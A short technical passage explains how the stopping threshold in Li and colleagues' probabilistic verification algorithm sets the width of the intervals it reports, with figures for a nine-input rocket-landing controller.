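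Li and colleagues' algorithm stops once every undecided box has a probability of at most 10^−5, so an interval 7.6 percentage points wide means at least 7,600 boxes are still undecided. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, they raised this limit to 10^−3, and the intervals were 8 to 65 points wide.
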